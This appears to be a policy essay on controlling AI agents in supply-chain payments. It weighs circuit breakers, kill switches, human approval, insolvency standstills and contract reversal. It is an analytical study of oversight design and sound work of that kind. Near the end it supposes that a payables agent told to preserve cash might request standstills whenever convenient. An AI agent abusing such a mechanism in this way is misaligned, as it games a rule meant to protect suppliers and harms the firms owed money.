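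The American evidence is more favourable. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that the four halts of March 2020 helped to stabilise the market, although prices swung more just after trading reopened. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, which represents the exchanges that run such halts, found that traders held back before the halts instead of rushing to sell, Markets Media reported. The triggers may explain part of the difference between the American and Chinese results. American halts come at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, and analysts told Fortune that China's triggers were too low and too close together. In Chen and colleagues' model, some halts can leave investors better off, so the magnet effect is not a reason to reject every halt.

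A trading halt helps most when the trouble ends before trading resumes. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a burst of mistaken orders that lasts a limited time, and some of the burst passes during the halt. But unpaid bills accumulate until payments resume.

### Choosing what to pause

A firm can pause some of its agents' actions and leave others running. The effects are very different:

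| Paused action | Who may lose from the pause | When the pause helps |
|---|---|---|
| Paying approved invoices | Suppliers, at once | Rarely |
| Paying into a changed bank account | One supplier, if the change was genuine | Suspected fraud |
| Placing orders | Suppliers, weeks later | Orders far above normal |
| Stopping deliveries or cutting credit | The seller, if the customer is insolvent | The customer is only illiquid |

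Suppose a buyer's agent pays each of 50 suppliers £10,000 a week, and a fault would make it pay one of them twice. Stopping all payments for a week prevents a £10,000 mistake, which the supplier would probably have refunded, but it also withholds £500,000 that the buyer owes. Fraud is more serious, since a thief won't send the money back, but the buyer can hold only the payments whose bank details have changed.

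When a firm switches off its payables agent, a fixed program should take over and pay the approved invoices on their due dates, as ordinary payment runs already do. The firm would need to keep a copy of the approved invoices outside the agent's system, because the fault may make the originals unusable. Change Healthcare's shutdown left hospitals unpaid because there was no good fallback, while Jaguar Land Rover managed to pay some invoices by hand.

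Pausing orders saves the buyer's cash but cuts its suppliers' income once payment for the missing orders would have fallen due. Limiting orders would reduce that income less than stopping them, and a spending cap steadied the ordering agents in the Beer Game. In the steel shortage described earlier, buyers raised their orders from 100 tonnes to 195. A limit of 120 would let them order a little extra without being billed for 195 tonnes when the mill recovered.

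Pausing reactions is more promising. In the earlier example where A pays 30 days late, pausing C's credit-control agent prevents the defaults at B and C, as long as B finds cash before the pause ends. But if B is insolvent, the pause increases C's loss. A supplier that ships £2,000 of goods a day on credit could lose another £20,000 during a pause of ten working days. The extra loss depends largely on whether the customer pays cash for new deliveries during the pause.

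### Kill switches and human approval

Davidovic and Tourpe argue for kill switches because settled payments are hard to reverse, but they warn that a badly designed switch adds dangers. A central switch can fail, an attacker could use it to block everyone's payments, and one shutdown could trigger others. They recommend spreading control across the payment system, responding in steps, making clear who has authority, and stopping only the part that is failing.

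A firm could restrict a payables agent in steps, first holding suspicious payments, then lowering the amount the agent may pay without approval, and only then handing the work to the fixed program. A speed limit on credit-control agents would work in a similar way. In the insurance example from the previous section, 50 suppliers each withdrew £20,000 of credit on the same afternoon. If each agent could lower a customer's limit by only £2,000 a day, the customer would lose £100,000 of credit on the first day instead of £1 million, and would have ten days to correct a false rumour or find a loan.

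*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests that cutting agents off from payment systems could serve as a kill switch. That might suit a single dangerous agent, but if regulators used it on payables agents that serve thousands of firms, those firms would miss their due dates at the same time. The February edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) records a similar worry. Some members of the group, which includes banks, technology companies and academics, gave the example of a kill switch that also impedes payments across the financial system.

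Human approval can also delay payments, as Davidovic and Tourpe note. A firm that receives 1,000 invoices a day and spends three minutes on each needs 50 hours of staff time daily. If it checks only the largest 1%, it needs half an hour. The largest 1% of the Romanian invoices made up 81% of the total value, so such checks would cover most of the money. But they would also put the largest payments in the queue, where delays do the most harm.

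Requiring approval takes much less of a manager's time when it applies only to decisions to stop deliveries. A seller with 1,000 customers may want to cut off only a few in a normal week, so a manager could look at each case. A day's delay usually costs the seller little, unless the customer is about to fail. In a slump, though, the queue would grow when speed mattered. If 200 customers paid late in one week and each review took 15 minutes, the manager would again need 50 hours. The firm would have to decide in advance how to treat customers still waiting for a review. Continuing deliveries up to their existing credit limits seems a sensible default.

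In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) says that relying on a person to oversee every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. The Bank is using simulations that could help it judge whether markets need new guardrails for faulty AI trading, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. On payments, Breeden's main concerns are consent, disputes and liability. Neither the trading discussion nor the payments discussion covers a supplier's agent that stops deliveries.

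A circuit breaker would also miss errors that build up gradually across firms. The June edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) distinguishes these correlated errors, which show up only when someone compares firms, from contagion that unfolds within minutes, for example after an outage. If thousands of payables agents each began paying a day later every month, no firm's figures would jump enough to trigger a halt.

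### Pauses the law already imposes

In the United States, a company that files for bankruptcy gets an automatic stay, which stops creditors from suing it, seizing its property or collecting old debts. A related rule generally overrides contract clauses that would end a contract just because the company is bankrupt. The company gains time to reorganise, but suppliers with old unpaid invoices have to wait, often for months. Their claims for goods delivered in the 20 days before the filing, and for anything they supply afterwards, rank ahead of ordinary unsecured debts.

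Courts sometimes let a bankrupt company pay old bills to suppliers it can't do without, but this can leave other firms short. After the American retailer Kmart filed for bankruptcy in 2002, it paid about 2,330 "critical" suppliers some $300 million in full. Another 2,000 or so suppliers and about 43,000 other unsecured creditors got around 10 cents on the dollar, mostly in shares. In 2004 an appeals court ruled that the evidence had not justified the special payments.

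The United Kingdom added a moratorium in 2020. A company that can't pay its debts, or is likely to become unable to, can get 20 working days of protection from creditors and extend it by another 20 without their consent. An insolvency practitioner must confirm that a rescue is likely. The company can put off most old supplier bills, but it must pay for new deliveries, wages and amounts due on its bank loans, so suppliers bear more of the cost than banks do. If B entered a moratorium in the four-firm chain, C could wait eight weeks for the 90 B owes it and would leave D 60 short on the due date.

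The same law stops most suppliers from ending a contract because their customer has entered an insolvency procedure. They can't demand payment of old bills as a condition of new deliveries either. A supplier may still stop supplying if the customer doesn't pay for new deliveries, or if a court agrees that continuing would cause the supplier hardship.

This protection could have its own magnet effect. If a customer's missed payment gives the supplier the right to end the contract, the supplier must use that right before the insolvency procedure starts or lose it until the procedure is over. A cautious credit-control agent therefore has a reason to end the contract early. Human managers have the same reason but may not notice the danger in time.

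Banking law has a much shorter pause. When a bank in the European Union fails, the authorities can stop its trading partners from ending their contracts until midnight at the end of the next working day, provided the bank's payments under those contracts continue. This gives the authorities time to move the contracts to a healthy bank. Of the existing legal pauses, this one comes closest to holding back reactions while payments continue.

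These protections mostly come too late to prevent a run by suppliers. Even the British moratorium, which can begin before a company is insolvent, requires the company to file papers with a court, pay an insolvency practitioner and announce the moratorium publicly. Only a few dozen companies used it in its first few years. Toys R Us said that nearly 40% of its suppliers stopped giving it normal credit within a week of the press report that it was considering bankruptcy, before it had filed.

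### A shorter, earlier standstill

Banks have sometimes agreed among themselves to hold off on demanding repayment while a troubled company looks for a solution. Under the London Approach, which the Bank of England promoted in the 1990s, a company's banks kept their credit lines open while accountants examined its books. The banks shared the cost of any new loans, which ranked ahead of old ones. The company usually kept paying its suppliers as normal.

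Agents could make something similar practical for supplier debts. No one appears to have tested the following design, which combines features of the legal pauses with the lessons from markets:

1. A customer that expects to miss a payment asks for a standstill. Its agent sends every supplier the same list of its debts, cash and expected receipts.
2. For ten working days, suppliers do not stop deliveries, cut credit limits or press for old bills.
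3. The customer uses its cash for wages and new deliveries. It pays nothing to its owners and does not favour one supplier's old bills over another's.
4. By the tenth day, the customer pays, shows a lender's commitment or agrees on new due dates. Otherwise, the suppliers are free to act.

Suppose a customer owes ten suppliers £100,000 each and buys £20,000 of goods a day from them in total. A late payment from one of its own buyers leaves it with only £12,000 a day for suppliers. During the standstill, it receives £200,000 of goods and pays £120,000 for them, so its debt to the suppliers grows by £80,000, or £8,000 each. If the customer fails, assume that suppliers recover 10% of what it owes them. Each supplier's position, after subtracting the value of new deliveries that the customer has not paid for, is:

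| What happens | Each supplier ends with |
|---|---|
| The customer recovers after the standstill | £100,000 |
| The customer fails after the standstill | £2,800 |
| All ten suppliers stop at once and the customer fails | £10,000 |
| One supplier gets out early with half its money | £50,000 for that supplier |

If the alternative is that all ten suppliers stop at once, the standstill is worthwhile when the customer has more than about a 7% chance of recovering. A supplier that could get out first with half its money would need that chance to be about 49% to prefer the standstill. Between those figures, all ten gain from a standstill that binds everyone, but each would rather get out before it starts.

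The suppliers fund this standstill by lending the extra £80,000. A law could rank that new debt ahead of the customer's old debts, but a contract could not impose this on creditors who had not signed it. Customers could instead pay into an insurance fund. If three in ten standstills failed and the fund lost the whole £80,000 each time, the average cost would be £24,000 per standstill. A customer that needed a standstill once every ten years would contribute about £2,400 a year, or 0.05% of its £5 million of purchases. In a slump many customers would need help at once, so the fund would probably need a government guarantee.

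Small suppliers might not survive ten days on 60% of their usual income. The customer could pay them in full and pay the larger ones less, which would shift the shortage to firms that usually have better access to loans. To avoid Kmart's problem of choosing favourites, the customer would have to decide this before the crisis, for example by protecting every supplier below a certain size.

If the standstill began automatically once three suppliers had withdrawn, it would create a magnet effect, because every agent would have a reason to be among the first three. Requiring each credit-control agent always to give ten working days' notice before stopping deliveries, whatever the other suppliers did, would remove that incentive. Agents might then send notices at the slightest doubt, since there would be no penalty for sending one. Keeping notices private between supplier and customer would at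 least prevent other agents from treating them as bad news.

The suppliers also need to be able to renegotiate during the pause. In the Chicago market, traders could change their orders during the five seconds, and trading resumed through an auction. Similarly, suppliers' agents could use a standstill to propose new due dates and credit limits, which would all take effect when it ended. If there was no deal, the suppliers could lower their limits gradually, so that ten agents would not all stop deliveries in the same minute.

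Agents could also abuse a standstill. A payables agent told to preserve cash might request one whenever it was convenient, since filling in the form would take seconds. Limiting each customer to one standstill a year and charging interest on every late bill would discourage this.

### Undoing what agents agreed

Another option is to let agents act immediately and reverse their mistakes later. The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* shows how difficult that can be. In April 2017, a fault stopped a program that supplied prices to Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, and most offers disappeared. The exchange's software then bought ether for two customers who had traded with borrowed money. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program offered ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate, when it lacked market prices. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth around 12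 bitcoin.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day. Its own terms described completed trades as irreversible, so B2C2 sued. In February 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled four to one that the reversal breached the contract. Quoine had argued that the trades rested on a mistake that B2C2 should not profit from. The majority reasoned that the programs had only done what they were written to do, so the court should ask what B2C2's programmer had known or had in mind. He had not known that anyone would trade at that price by mistake. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed the reversal because any reasonable trader who saw the prices would have recognised a serious error.

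The majority's test is difficult to apply to an AI agent, because the agent may choose a price or payment date that no programmer considered. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed part of this problem in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national laws. Under it, a contract can be valid even if no person reviewed what the software did. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person or firm using it. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (Munday, 2026) also starts from the premise that people always deploy AI agents.

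An optional article of the model law covers actions by a firm's system that the firm could not reasonably have expected. The other party can't rely on such an action if it knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it. This rule looks closer to Mance's view than to the majority's, and it might have helped Quoine's customers.

Pausing agents would help much less in a payment chain, where most damaging actions look normal. A supplier that stops deliveries after a missed payment usually has a contractual right to do so. A buyer's agent that negotiates 60 days to pay instead of 30 has done nothing the supplier's agent would flag as a mistake.

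Clear rules make transactions easier to reverse. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled trades made at more than 60% away from pre-crash prices, because their rules allowed them to cancel obvious errors. CME Group still called for uniform cancellation standards, set in advance. A platform that runs agents for buyers and sellers could write similar rules into its contracts. But cancelling a share trade only means returning money and shares, whereas by the time an agent's decision is reversed, a factory may already have closed because its parts did not arrive.

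*Quoine v B2C2* took almost three years to reach its final judgment, but a customer that lost its deliveries by mistake could fail within weeks. It would be safer for an agent's decision to stop deliveries to take effect only after two working days, so that either firm could correct an error before it did damage. Applying the same delay to payments would make every last-minute payment two days late, unless the agent also had to start the payment two days earlier.
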